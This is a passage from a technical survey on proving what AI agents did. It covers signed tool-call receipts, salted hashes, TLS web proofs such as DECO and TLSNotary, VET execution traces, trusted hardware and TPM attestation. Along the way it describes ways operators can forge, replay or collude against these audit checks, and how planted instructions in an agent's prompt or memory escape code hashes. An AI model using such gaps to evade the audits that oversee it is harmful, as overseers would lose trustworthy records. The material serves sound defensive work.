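The cryptography takes little computing time. Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a 467-byte receipt, using ten runs of 1,000 receipts each, after a warm-up, on an Apple M2 laptop that was busy with other work. A mock log ran in the same process. The slowest 1% of receipts took at least about 1.5 milliseconds to create, and the median time to verify one was 0.28 milliseconds. At these speeds, a service answering 1,000 calls a second would use a little under half of one processor core for receipts, and an owner could check 100,000 of them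 in about 32 seconds.

These figures leave out network time, and some real public logs also batch entries before adding them. Figuera suggests that the service answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. This keeps the agent fast, but the manufacturer might not see an order's receipt until the order has gone through.

### Why a bare hash does not hide 412

Sello encrypts its receipts, but many other formats leave them readable and rely on hashes to keep the data private. Hashing works for a long document but not for a stock count, because a rival of the supplier could hash all 10,000 likely answers in well under a second and find that the count is 412. xkumakichi (2026) acknowledges in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* that hashing doesn't make guessable values private, but the draft's signed fields include nothing to prevent guessing.

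The remedy is a *salt*, a random value that the signer adds before hashing and leaves out of the public record. In an optional mode of Farley's format, the signer would hash this:

`{"name":"quantity","salt":"(22 random characters)","value":412}`

Those 22 characters encode 16 random bytes, the shortest salt that Farley allows, and he recommends 32. Sixteen bytes have 2^128 possible values, so the rival would have to try up to 10,000 × 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^42, combinations. At a trillion hashes a second, that would take around 10^23 years.

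Each field has its own salt, and the signature covers one hash that combines the hashes of all the fields. The vendor can therefore show an auditor the quantity without revealing the price, by handing over 412, its salt and the few other hashes needed to recompute the combined one. Hashing the field's name along with its value stops the vendor from passing off a quantity of 412 as a price of 412.

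Fresh salts also hide repeated answers. Without them, identical answers produce identical hashes, so the rival learns that the stock hasn't moved. But somebody has to store the salts. If the vendor loses one, nobody can match even a correct copy of the answer to the record.

Receipts in the same draft can expose short answers. To cover data too large to embed, a receipt may carry an unsalted hash of it, its size and, optionally, its first 256 characters. The stock answer is 29 bytes long, so the preview would include all of it.

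Sello's hashes are unsalted too, but they are encrypted, so only the owner can test guesses against them. The header is readable, so anyone who reads the log can see which service key signed each receipt and which receipts share a token, and can work out how often one agent calls the supplier. The header also contains a plain hash of the token, so a predictable token could be guessed, just as the stock count could. Figuera requires tokens to contain at least 128 bits of unpredictable data.

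### Two signatures on one record

A record with two signatures is better evidence only if the keys belong to parties with different interests. *Is that MCP request actually from your AI agent*, by Signet's developer willamhou, describes how Signet moved towards having both sides sign. In the first version, the agent signed every request, but no server checked the signature. Later versions tie the response to the request and let the tool's server verify the agent's signature before acting. The server can then sign its response together with the agent's receipt. If the vendor held the agent's key and the supplier held the server's, neither could produce a false record of the stock query without the other.

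Prismer-AI, however, offers server signatures for cases "when you control both sides". Two signatures from one company give an outsider little more assurance than one. Signet also has a proxy mode that needs no change to the tool's server. In that mode, the proxy produces both signatures for the local audit log and by default uses a temporary key for the server's signature. Someone who later finds two valid signatures on the record of the stock query could easily mistake the second for the supplier's.

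In XAIP, xkumakichi's format, the signers are instead the agent and the "caller", the party that delegated the task to the agent. In the example, the caller is the manufacturer, and the supplier need not take part. The agent sends the record to the manufacturer's software, which signs it and returns the signature without releasing its key. If the manufacturer declines to sign, the record carries only the agent's signature, and xkumakichi advises giving it less weight.

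By signing, the manufacturer accepts the record as a fair account of what it delegated, but doesn't confirm that it saw the supplier's answer. This second signature makes it harder for the manufacturer to deny having asked for the stock query and for the agent to invent a task from the manufacturer, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence that the supplier answered 412.

The manufacturer's signature may not reflect anyone's judgment either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that proving a key holder produced a signature is reliably achievable, but proving that a human understood and intended the specific effect is an open problem. If the manufacturer's software signs every record automatically, it could sign the order for 200 units without anyone there having looked at it.

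### Collusion, repeated receipts and stolen keys

Having the supplier hold the key doesn't help if the supplier takes part in the fraud. Suppose the vendor earns a commission on each order and agrees with the supplier to report orders that never took place. The supplier's receipts would pass every check in Sello. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services. A real order would probably also leave receipts from a payment service and a carrier, so their absence would look suspicious. He doesn't formalize this comparison, and he calls it an extra layer of defense, not a cryptographic guarantee. Two-sided receipts have the same weakness because an agent and caller acting together can sign a record of something that never happened, as xkumakichi accepts.

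A service can also repeat a true receipt. If the supplier encrypts and signs the record of one order twice, the two receipts contain different bytes because the encryption uses fresh randomness each time, so the manufacturer might count 400 units instead of 200. Sello tells the owner to treat receipts as one event if they have the same service key, token, type of call, question, answer and time to the nearest second. This catches careless duplicates, but the supplier writes the time itself, so a dishonest one could date the second copy a minute later. The manufacturer would do better to compare order numbers, which should differ between real orders.

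Someone who steals the supplier's signing key can sign false receipts until other parties learn of the theft. Farley treats every receipt signed with a compromised key as suspect. Sello rejects only those that entered the log after the key's published revocation time, so that older ones can stay valid. XAIP requires verifiers to use the signer's current keys, which blocks a stolen key once its owner removes it but can also make genuine older receipts impossible to verify.

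Some receipts include the public key used to check their signatures. If a verifier trusts that key, an attacker can forge a receipt without stealing the signer's private key, by signing it with a new key and enclosing the matching public key. After a public test exposed this problem in an earlier draft, Farley added a rule telling verifiers to get the key through a separate, authenticated channel. Sello uses a registry file signed by a central operator, an arrangement Figuera describes as a stopgap. Whoever signs that file could list a false key for the supplier.

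### Why a service would agree to sign

According to Figuera, no services have adopted Sello in 2026 because no regulation, commercial pressure or user demand gives them a reason to sign.

Companies that run the called services also have reasons to refuse to sign. If a supplier's system reports 412 units when the warehouse holds 90, the supplier can dispute whose software made the mistake unless the answer was signed, in which case the signature is evidence against it. The supplier would also have to protect another key and deal with the consequences if it leaked.

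Figuera suggests three things that might change this. The first is regulation, specifically the logging and record-keeping duties in Articles 12 and 26 of the EU AI Act. Those duties concern high-risk AI systems and the organizations that deploy them, and a supplier's stock database is normally neither. The vendor might ask for receipts because of the law, but the supplier wouldn't be obliged to provide them. The second is payment. If the networks that handle agents' payments settled only calls with receipts, the supplier would have an immediate reason to sign, but a network would first have to impose that rule on its own customers. The third is that services that sign might be able to charge more, if buyers value receipts enough to pay for them.

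Suppliers seem more likely to sign their responses to orders than to queries. The agent's signature on an order gives the supplier some protection if the customer later denies having ordered 200 units. In a two-sided exchange, the supplier gets that signature in return for its own. Under Sello, the supplier is asked to sign but gets no signed request in return. The supplier has little to gain from a signed stock query, because a query doesn't put it at the same risk. A large manufacturer could still require signed answers in its purchasing contracts, but a small customer would have to accept the supplier's system as it is.

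## Proving what an outside source told the agent

The supplier may see no reason to sign its stock answers, but it already sends them over an encrypted connection, and its server must prove its identity when the connection opens. However, the vendor can't use a saved copy of the encrypted session to prove to the auditor that the 412 came from the supplier, because the vendor's runtime could have written the answer itself.

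### Why a saved session convinces nobody

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind https addresses, begins with a handshake. The supplier's server presents a certificate and signs a temporary public key. The two ends then compute shared secret keys, which protect everything they send afterwards. Each message carries a message authentication code, a tag that exposes changes, but either end can make a valid one. The runtime could therefore write an answer of 500 itself, encrypt it with the key for the server's messages and attach a valid tag. The server's signature doesn't help, because it covers the temporary key and not the answers that follow.

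*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) considers a more elaborate version of the same idea, in which the vendor keeps the encrypted traffic and later proves in zero knowledge that it decrypts to 412 with a valid tag. Even a flawless proof would not show that the traffic was real, because the runtime had the keys and could have encrypted anything. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares a session without a witness to a screenshot, and adds that nobody can bring in the witness afterwards. So either the supplier must sign its answers, or someone other than the vendor must take part during the session.

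### Answers that the source signs

HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published as RFC 9421 in 2024, is a standard way to sign an ordinary web response. The server chooses which parts of the message to cover, such as the status code and certain headers, and sends the signature in a separate header. To cover the body, it adds a header containing a hash of the body and signs that header. The signature can also cover parts of the request, such as its address. If the signed address contains the product code, the vendor can't pass off the 412 for A-17 as an answer about A-18. Unlike a Sello receipt, a signed response needs no token or public log. The vendor keeps the response and shows it to the auditor, who needs only the supplier's public key to verify it.

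A website could also sign its data at a lower level, in TLS itself. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) mentions TLS-N, a modified TLS that signs the data it carries, but every website would have to upgrade to it. Zhang and colleagues also object that in any scheme that depends on the server, the company that signs the data decides which data its users can prove to others. For example, a supplier could sign its prices but not its delivery record.

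### A relay inside protected hardware

The other two remedies require no change to the supplier's server. Town Crier, a system from 2016, places a relay between the client and that server, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The relay opens the TLS session, so the shared keys stay in the TEE and the vendor never has them. It then signs the supplier's answer with a key that only the attested relay software can use.

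The drawback is that the relay reads everything, including the vendor's password for the supplier's system. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that the TEE now has to keep data secret as well as run the right program, which is harder. Attackers have read data out of such hardware without altering the program. Using several relays that check one another would make a false answer less likely, according to Zhang and colleagues, but wouldn't protect the password, because one compromised relay is enough to leak it. *VET Your Agent* therefore recommends these relays for public or low-sensitivity data such as market prices.

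### A notary that cannot read the traffic

A notary takes part in the session but can't read it, and the result is called a *web proof*. The idea goes back to an April 2013 post on a Bitcoin forum (TLSNotary, 2025). Bitcoin traders wanted proof that a bank transfer had taken place, and the bank's website already showed the transfer. TLSNotary is now an open-source project at a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation. DECO works on the same principle, and Zhang and colleagues published a security proof for it.

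In DECO, the stock query would use a fixed public point, G, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a secret number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result.

1. The runtime contacts the supplier's server, which sends its certificate and a signed temporary public key, Y_S = s_S·G, where s_S is its secret number. The runtime forwards both to the notary, and each of them checks the certificate and signature.
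2. The notary picks a secret s_V and sends s_V·G to the runtime. The runtime picks its own secret s_P and sends the server the sum, s_P·G + s_V·G. To the server this looks like any other client's key.
3. The server multiplies the sum by s_S to get the shared secret Z = s_P·Y_S + s_V·Y_S. The runtime can compute only the first term and the notary only the second, so neither knows Z.
4. From these two terms, the runtime and the notary derive the session keys by secure two-party computation, a method for computing a joint result without either side showing the other its input. With one common type of encryption, the runtime receives the whole encryption key but only a share of the MAC key, k = k_P + k_V. The notary holds k_V.
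5. The runtime writes the query and computes its tag together with the notary. It then encrypts both and sends them to the supplier.
6. The supplier's answer arrives. The runtime passes it to the notary in encrypted form, which commits the runtime to it, and only then does the notary release k_V.
7. The runtime can now check the supplier's tag, and could also forge one, but the notary already has the encrypted answer. The runtime reveals the parts it wants to reveal and proves that they match.

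Another common type of encryption uses one key for both secrecy and the tags, so the two sides have to split that key and encrypt jointly, which takes more work. In Zhang and colleagues' test over a long-distance network, the handshake took 2.85 seconds and the query took 2.52 seconds. The zero-knowledge proofs in their sample applications took another 3 to 13 seconds.

In DECO, the party that wants to be convinced acts as the notary. TLSNotary also lets a separate notary sign commitments to the data and the server's identity. The vendor can keep these commitments and open them later for an auditor. According to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, such a notary learns the time of the session, the length of each request and response, the number of round trips and the type of encryption, but not which server the runtime contacted. The lengths can reveal a little about the data, since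 an answer of 1412 is one byte longer than an answer of 412.

The vendor can show the auditor the quantity and hide its password and the price. But revealing only fragments allows a different kind of cheating, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with a bank customer. He sends customer service a message containing the text `"balance": $5000`, opens his message list in the same session, and reveals just those characters, which the bank's server did send, as though they were his balance. To prevent this, DECO makes the customer prove where the fragment sits in the structure of the page. An agent's runtime could cheat in the same way with a comment field on an order form.

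### Whose word a web proof rests on

Only the party that took part in the session can rely on the mathematics alone. The auditor wasn't there and can't rule out that the vendor and the notary invented the session together. The notary's signature is therefore an attested message like those in the earlier sections, and the notary needs to be independent of the vendor. If the vendor runs the notary, the auditor has only the vendor's word. If the manufacturer takes the notary's place, it doesn't have to trust a third party, but it has to be online for every call, and anyone who suspects the manufacturer won't be persuaded by its proof.

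TLSNotary suggests reducing this trust by requiring signatures from several independent notaries. Each notary needs its own session, so the runtime would have to repeat the query for each one. Repeating a stock check is harmless, though the count might change between sessions, but repeating an order request would place duplicate orders. Splitting the notary's role among several parties in a single session would avoid the repetition. Grigor and colleagues list this as one way to set up a notary in practice, but TLSNotary, whose developers would have to build it, describes it as not yet practical.

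The joint computation is also slow on ordinary connections. For a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response, TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports 3.6 seconds over fiber, 10.4 over mobile 5G and 14.5 over cable, each an average of ten runs on a simulated network. Much of this time is spent uploading about 30 MB of preparatory data. In a newer *proxy mode*, the notary relays and records the encrypted traffic, and the runtime proves afterwards that its keys match the handshake the notary saw. Proxy mode took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds on the same connections. An operator's servers usually have fast connections, where the difference between the two methods is smaller.

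The faster mode is secure only if the network connection between the notary and the supplier is. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) explains that an attacker who can redirect that connection can put a fake server at the other end. The supplier also sees the request coming from the notary's address instead of the vendor's. Many websites block traffic from data centers, so the supplier may reject the request if the notary runs in one.

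The software supports TLS 1.2 but not TLS 1.3, so it doesn't work with suppliers that accept only TLS 1.3. PSE's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused and gives the second half of 2026 as the target for a production-ready release.

### VET, a proof for a whole run

A web proof covers one exchange, but even the order of 200 units involves several. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) combines proofs of separate exchanges into a proof about an agent's run. Grigor and colleagues assume that the operator is fully malicious and may swap the model, alter what the agent reads, or write outputs by hand and present them as the agent's.

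They define an agent as a *core*, which is the language model, and a set of tools. A tool turns one piece of text into another. The core takes the transcript so far and returns some text together with a set of tool calls. With Σ* for all possible texts, V for the names of the tools and P for the set of all subsets:

tool: Σ* → Σ*

Core: Σ* → Σ* × P(V × Σ*)

An *execution trace* is the sequence of steps (y⁰, T⁰), (y¹, T¹), … , (yⁿ, Tⁿ). In each step, y is the core's text and T lists the tool calls with their inputs and results. The trace of the purchase would have three steps:

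| Step | Text from the core | Tool, input and result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | `get_stock`, A-17, 412 |
| 1 | None | `place_order`, 200 units of A-17, confirmation |
| 2 | "the supplier's system shows 412 units in stock, so I ordered 200" | None |

An output is authentic if it occurs in a valid trace, either as the core's text or as the input to a tool. In this example, the vendor must supply five proofs, three for the core's steps and two for the tool calls. The auditor's software checks each proof and then checks that they fit together, for example that the 412 from step 0 is part of the transcript that went into step 1. The separate receipts described earlier did not connect the query to the order. A trace establishes that the 412 was in the model's input when it generated the order for 200 units, but not that the 412 was the reason for the order.

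The auditor also needs to know which agent the proofs should describe. VET specifies this in an *Agent Identity Document* (AID), which lists the core and every tool, along with the method for checking each one. In a sample AID, the entry for the core gives the model's name, its web address, the TLSNotary version and the notary's public key. It also gives hashes of the procedures that turn the agent's text into web requests and the responses back into text. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identifier, so changing the declared model or notary changes the identifier.

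Grigor and colleagues then prove a composition theorem. The combined scheme accepts honest runs and leaves an attacker only a negligible chance of forging a proof, provided that each component's proof system does the same. This holds because if the auditor's software accepts a false output although the transcript is consistent, at least one component proof must be a forgery. With five proofs, and a chance of at most ε of forging each, the chance of accepting such an output is at most 5ε.

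The theorem covers only those attackers that every component can withstand:

Adv_A = Adv_Core ∩ Adv_tool 1 ∩ Adv_tool 2 ∩ …

Adv is the class of attackers that a proof system resists. If the core's proof relies on a notary and the stock query's proof on a TEE, an attacker who corrupts the notary or breaks the TEE can fake part of the trace.

VET also makes an assumption that matters more to the manufacturer, which is that every outside component behaves as its interface specifies and doesn't collude with the operator. A web proof can establish that Anthropic's server returned a certain text to a request for Claude Haiku 4.5, but VET assumes that this model generated the text. It also assumes that the supplier's stock system is accurate, so it assumes premise 5 rather than testing it. VET doesn't cover the commission fraud described earlier either.

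Grigor and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The operator can present an old proof as new, and they suggest preventing this with timestamps or public sources of fresh random numbers. The operator can also show only the runs it likes. Finally, their definitions cover only a single core that makes its calls in sequence, while many newer agents work in parallel or in groups.

### What the proofs cost

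The tests ran on small Google Cloud machines and used real model services, with a request of 500 bytes and a response of 1 KB per message. Grigor and colleagues compared direct calls with a TEE relay and with web proofs. Average times in seconds, with the multiple of a direct call in brackets, were:

| Model | Direct call | TEE relay | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
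| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 (1.05) | 3.30 (1.51) | 7.30 (3.35) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 (1.09) | 2.46 (1.37) | 6.61 (3.67) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 (1.02) | 5.34 (1.16) | 8.86 (1.93) |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 (1.00) | 1.33 (1.77) | 5.94 (7.89) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 (1.18) | 1.59 (1.77) | 6.03 (6.70) |

According to the paper's abstract, a call with a web proof typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. This is true of the first message for all five models, but by the 32nd message four of them exceed that limit. Over a 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5, calls with proofs averaged 4.20 seconds, about 2.3 times as long as a direct call. The multiples for later messages may be somewhat too high, because the baseline is a single first call, and direct calls may also slow down as a conversation grows.

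Setup time grows with the conversation because each request to a model normally repeats everything said so far, and a notarized channel takes longer to prepare the more data it has to carry. With one channel for a whole session, setup took about 9.8 seconds for six messages, the most the notary could handle. Grigor and colleagues instead open a new channel for each message and prepare the next, larger one while the current call is running. This cut setup to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 messages. It works better with slow models, which leave more time for the preparation. Summarizing older messages, as Codex does, would keep setup time down.

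The notaries that Grigor and colleagues set up accepted at most 64 KB in each direction per session. An agent that reads one long web page and sends it to its model could exceed this limit. The third notary in the tests was a free public server, which has since closed, according to TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)*. A vendor that wanted to use VET today would have to find another independent notary or run its own inside a TEE, so that the auditor can at least check the notary's software. Running the notary in a TEE lengthened a 32-message session in the tests by about 12%, from 136 to 152 seconds.

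### A trading agent with proofs

To test VET, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, an agent that manages a crypto portfolio. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and prediction-market data from Polymarket, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade, and sends its trades to a decentralized exchange together with the trace. Its AID lists two proof methods. A TEE relay handles the calls for market data because that data is public. Calls to the model use web proofs because they contain an access key and could contain a private prompt.

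Over 20 runs for each method, a trading decision took 5.80 seconds with web proofs for the model and 4.20 seconds with a TEE relay. The extra 1.6 seconds matters little for an agent that trades at intervals, but it does matter for one that competes on speed. The trial did not measure resistance to attack or the quality of the trades. Anyone can check that a trade came from the declared model after it received certain prices, but not that those prices were correct. If CoinGecko had published a wrong price, the agent would have made a bad trade and the trace would still have verified.

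### From a genuine answer to a true one

Web proofs guard against one fraud discussed earlier, in which a dishonest vendor connects the genuine runtime to an imitation of the supplier's system. The imitation would need a certificate for the supplier's domain. The auditor has to specify that domain in advance, since the vendor could register a similar name and get a valid certificate for it.

These protocols don't detect errors in the server's own data, such as a database that shows 412 units when the warehouse holds 90. The formal definition in *DECO* assumes an honest server, so it treats the server's response as true. That is a reasonable way to define the protocol's security, but the manufacturer can't use the resulting proof as evidence that the server was right.

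Proof of what a source told the agent is better evidence for some facts than for others. Some facts are true largely because an institution has recorded them. A doctor's license being valid means little more than that the licensing authority's register lists it as valid, and the same goes for a bank balance or an order that the supplier has accepted. For these, proving what the institution's system answered comes close to proving the fact. Physical facts, such as a stock count, are generally different because the record only describes them, as a supplier's database describes what is on the shelves.

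*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a model that relies on institutions to sign the facts they hold. The agent can plan freely but can't carry out a high-risk action on its own. It announces the action to a hub, which replies with a random identifier and a list of the facts it requires. The agent then collects a signed statement of each fact from the responsible source. The signature covers the fact, the identifier and an expiry time, so neither the agent nor the hub can reuse the statement for another action. In Farley's format, the budget office's statement was not tied to a specific order in this way.

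Salfeld-Nebgen's system is so far a proof of concept. In one example, an agent tries to deploy new software. The hub requires signed statements from the testing system, the code review system and the security scanner. Its policy permits deployment only if the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two people approved it, no review comments remain open, and the scan found no serious vulnerabilities. The hub blocks deployment if any statement is missing, has expired or carries the wrong identifier.

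Salfeld-Nebgen states that the hub checks whether a source signed a fact, not whether the fact is true. His design gives each source a different fact, so no source checks another, and a single false statement can let a bad action through. If three sources were each right 99% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 97% of the time. A short expiry time limits the risk that a fact changes after signing, but it makes the agent collect its evidence more often.

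For physical facts, the manufacturer could ask for measurements instead of database entries. A camera or scale in the warehouse could hold its own key and sign each reading immediately. This avoids a clerk's typing errors, and any later edit to the picture would invalidate the signature. But the signature proves only that the sensor recorded that image or weight. The supplier could point the camera at a large print of full shelves, or at 412 empty boxes, and put sandbags on the scale.

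Some precautions make it harder to deceive the manufacturer with a staged scene. The auditor could send a new number to be shown on a card in the picture, which works like a nonce and rules out an old photograph. The auditor could also combine a camera with a scale, or have a person open a few boxes at random. None of these precautions is cryptographic, and someone has to decide how much checking an order of 200 units deserves.

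An agent can also ask several sources about the same fact. If three sources were each wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another, all three would be wrong about once in 8,000 cases. Independence is hard to establish, though. The warehouse operator's website and a trade portal may both take their numbers from the supplier's database, in which case three matching answers come from one source. A 1% chance of an error in that database would be 80 times as large as the 1 in 8,000 chance. A web proof for each answer won't reveal the shared database, because it identifies the server that sent the number but not where that server got it.

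Using several notaries doesn't replace using several sources either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a program on a blockchain could query several DECO nodes and accept the majority answer. That protects against a dishonest node, but if all the nodes query the same supplier and its count is wrong, they will all report the wrong count. For the stock query, better second sources would be the carrier that delivered the goods to the warehouse or an insurer that has inspected it, since they learned about the goods in a different way.

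The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), whose announcement is dated 9 November 2026, wants to work on this problem with a £2.4 million grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* starts from a similar case, in which a manufacturer's agent is looking for a supplier, and the supplier's agent makes claims about its production, carbon footprint and finances that rest on confidential records. CCTI aims to develop attestations that bind data to its sources, and proofs that combine them without disclosing the data. It hypothesizes that these would benefit negotiating agents. If the supplier's carbon figure were bound to signed readings from its electricity meter, the supplier could no longer adjust the figure to suit the customer, but the manufacturer would still have to find out whether the meter covers the whole factory.

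## Hardware evidence of the software that ran

A web proof can show the auditor that the supplier's server sent 412, but not which program on the vendor's machine received it. Evidence that release 4.2 was running has to come from something the vendor can't rewrite. This is usually a chip that accumulates hashes of what the machine loads and signs the result with a key the vendor can't read.

### Measured boot

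A computer starts in stages, each of which loads the next. In a *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the chip before handing over control. The chip is often a TPM. It holds a small set of registers, and software can change one of the registers used for boot only by extending it:

new = H(old ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. If the register starts at zero, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the hashes of the bootloader, the operating system and release 4.2, it takes these values in turn:

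r₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁)

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂)

r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ m₃)

The final value depends on every component and on their order. If an intruder has altered the operating system, the bootloader adds the altered system's hash to the register before that system runs. The altered system can then send a false hash for the next program it loads, but it can't remove its own, because only a restart clears the register. To hide the change, it would have to find a measurement that turns the current value into the expected one, and nobody knows how to do that.

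The first boot stage has to be hard to change because no earlier stage measures it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes AMD's version, a small program that AMD permanently stores in the processor at manufacture.

The auditor couldn't tell from r₃ alone which component had changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the separate measurements. The log needs no protection of its own, because a verifier repeats the calculation from the logged values, and the result won't match the register if anyone has edited the log.

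### The quote and the chip maker's endorsement

To inspect the machine, a verifier sends it a nonce. The machine returns a quote, which contains the measurements, the nonce and a signature over both, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains. The verifier must then check that a genuine chip made the signature, that the measurements match the reference values for release 4.2, and that the quote is recent.

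The chip maker's endorsement shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. Without it, the vendor could create a key in ordinary software and sign any register values it liked. For AMD's server processors, the verifier follows a chain of certificates from the key that signed the report up to AMD's root key. AMD runs a service that supplies these certificates.

A chip can be genuine and still run old firmware with a known flaw. AMD therefore ties the signing key to the firmware version. In simplified form, the chip starts from a root secret s₂₅₅ and computes

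sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

down to the number of the installed version. Firmware with version number 7 receives s₇ and derives its signing key from that. It could compute s₆, but to get s₈ it would have to reverse the hash. An attacker who breaks version 7 therefore can't sign a report that claims version 8, provided that the root secret stays secret.

For recency, Birkholz and colleagues describe three methods:

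- **Timestamp.** The machine includes the time in the signed data, and the verifier rejects anything too old. Their clocks have to agree, and the vendor must not be able to set the machine's clock.
- **Nonce.** A nonce needs no clock, but it does need a live exchange for each quote.
- **Epoch identifier.** A trusted party sends a new value to everyone at intervals, and machines include the latest one in their quotes. One value serves many machines, but a quote can be replayed until the next value arrives.

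An auditor who reads the stock record months later could not have sent a nonce when the agent made the query. Either someone else must have sent one then and kept the value, or the record must rely on a timestamp or an epoch identifier.

### Protected areas and confidential GPUs

Measured boot records what a machine loaded, but doesn't stop the vendor's administrator from changing the runtime's memory afterward. A TEE adds that protection. Intel's SGX isolates part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, called a *confidential virtual machine*. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and is meant to keep out the host's software, even if an attacker has full control of the host. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the aim as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures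 it and from the customer who controls the data.

A TEE can also provide the protected signing key that premises 1 and 3 of the earlier argument require. After it starts, the runtime creates `k-3` inside the protected area, and the quote covers its public half. The relays that fetch web data inside a TEE work the same way.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) applies the idea to a whole agent. The processor in its system, Omega, measures a small monitor before the confidential virtual machine starts. As the firmware and kernel load, the monitor has them measured into a virtual TPM and compares the measurements with reference values. When the agent finishes a request, Omega hashes the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines the hashes with the measurements of the model, the data and the agent's policy, adds the user's nonce, and returns one report. The manufacturer could use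 such a report to check that a particular configuration produced a particular answer.

Large models normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), which the central processor's protection doesn't cover by itself. Some Nvidia GPUs therefore have their own protected mode and attestation key. According to Fortanix, a security software vendor, the GPU's report covers its identity, firmware version, driver state and memory isolation settings. A verifier compares these with reference values that Nvidia publishes, and a combined check also covers the central processor. Fortanix's list doesn't include the model, so the software that loads the weights has to hash them, and the auditor needs to attest that software too.

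### Tying a record to a quote

A quote about the vendor's machine and a record of the stock query are still separate documents. Sokolov's link between them, a hash of the outcome inside the quote, uses a field in which the requester can place data of its own. The chip signs this field with everything else. He combines the hash with the nonce:

signed data = register values, plus a value computed from H(outcome) and the nonce

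Including a hash of the quote in the record isn't enough, because a forger could write a new record that refers to the same quote, and the quote would still verify.

Sokolov's 2026 test, which earlier examples drew on, used one workstation and an emulated TPM. A simulated boot filled registers 0 to 3, and register 3 held a value that represented the model. He made up an action record, had the emulator sign a quote over the registers and the combined value, and ran four cases through a small checking program.

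| Case | What Sokolov presented | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | The expected registers and a fresh nonce | "Attested": the signature was valid and the registers matched |
| Changed model measurement | A different value in register 3 | "Contested": the signature was valid but the registers did not match |
| Replayed quote | The first quote against a new nonce | "Expired": the nonce check failed |
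| Forged outcome | A different outcome with the first quote | Rejected before any verdict |

Sokolov gives each action a second verdict, "Authorised", "Unauthorised" or "Indeterminate", which depends on permissions and not on hardware. Combined with the three values of the first verdict, this makes nine possible pairs. The most useful pair for an auditor is a first verdict of "Contested" with a second of "Authorised". The experiment produced only three of the pairs, because the made-up record was authorised in every case.

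The test used an emulated chip, a placeholder for the model's hash and a synthetic record, with no working agent. The checking program was a stand-in that compared signatures, nonces and registers but didn't examine a chip maker's endorsement. Sokolov keeps the script and results and offers them on request.

### A real verifier that ignored the nonce

In *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, Sokolov (2026) replaced the stand-in with Project Veraison, an open-source verifier. The TPM was again an emulator, but this time the hash of the outcome went into register 4. Veraison returned "affirming" for the good state and "contraindicated" both when he measured a different outcome and when he altered one byte of the signed data.

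Veraison can report on several aspects of a machine, but here its "affirming" result covered only the executable software, and it recorded "no assertion" for the rest. A manufacturer that saw only the overall status could easily think the result covered more than the software.

The run also exposed a more serious gap. Veraison's unmodified reference scheme for TPMs never compared the nonce in the quote with the one the verifier had sent. An old quote with a valid signature and matching registers could therefore have passed as current, though Sokolov didn't test this by replaying one. He notes that the scheme is a community reference, not a production service. The fix is to have the scheme extract the signed nonce and the verifier's policy compare it with the one sent. The same mistake would be easy to make elsewhere, since everything appears to work without the comparison until someone replays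 a quote.

Putting outcomes into registers creates another difficulty. Each new outcome produces a new register value, so no list of approved values can include it. For the test, Sokolov gave Veraison the expected value for that one record in advance, which would be impractical for an agent that makes hundreds of calls. He suggests approving the register's value before the record goes in and having the verifier compute the rest:

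expected = H(approved value ‖ hash of the record)

The verifier combines this register value with the values of the other quoted registers and compares the result with the signed quote. The vendor can then add records without the auditor approving each one, and the auditor can still detect a change to the underlying software.

### What the code hash leaves out

The hash of release 4.2 covers the program's files, but the agent's behavior also depends on its system prompt (its standing instructions), tools, settings and any notes it keeps between tasks. The vendor could add "prefer suppliers that pay us commission" to the prompt without changing any program file. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, because someone can alter the prompt or misuse the tools without changing the model.

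*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) measures the parts that Sokolov's registers left out. Its monitor compares the model, the code of each approved tool and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if any of them differs. However, the system is a simulation and lacks the hardware that would give an outsider reason to believe the result. Its checks also run inside the same process as the agent. It does not measure the underlying machine or the container that holds the software, or check agents that the request reaches later.

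An auditor can compare the hash of a fixed part, such as a prompt, with an approved reference value. An agent's memory changes as the agent works, so the auditor can't use this comparison to establish beforehand that the memory is harmless. The runtime can still hash the memory at the start of each task and include the hash in the record. An auditor who later obtains a copy of the memory can use the hash to confirm that it is the right one, and can read it for planted instructions.

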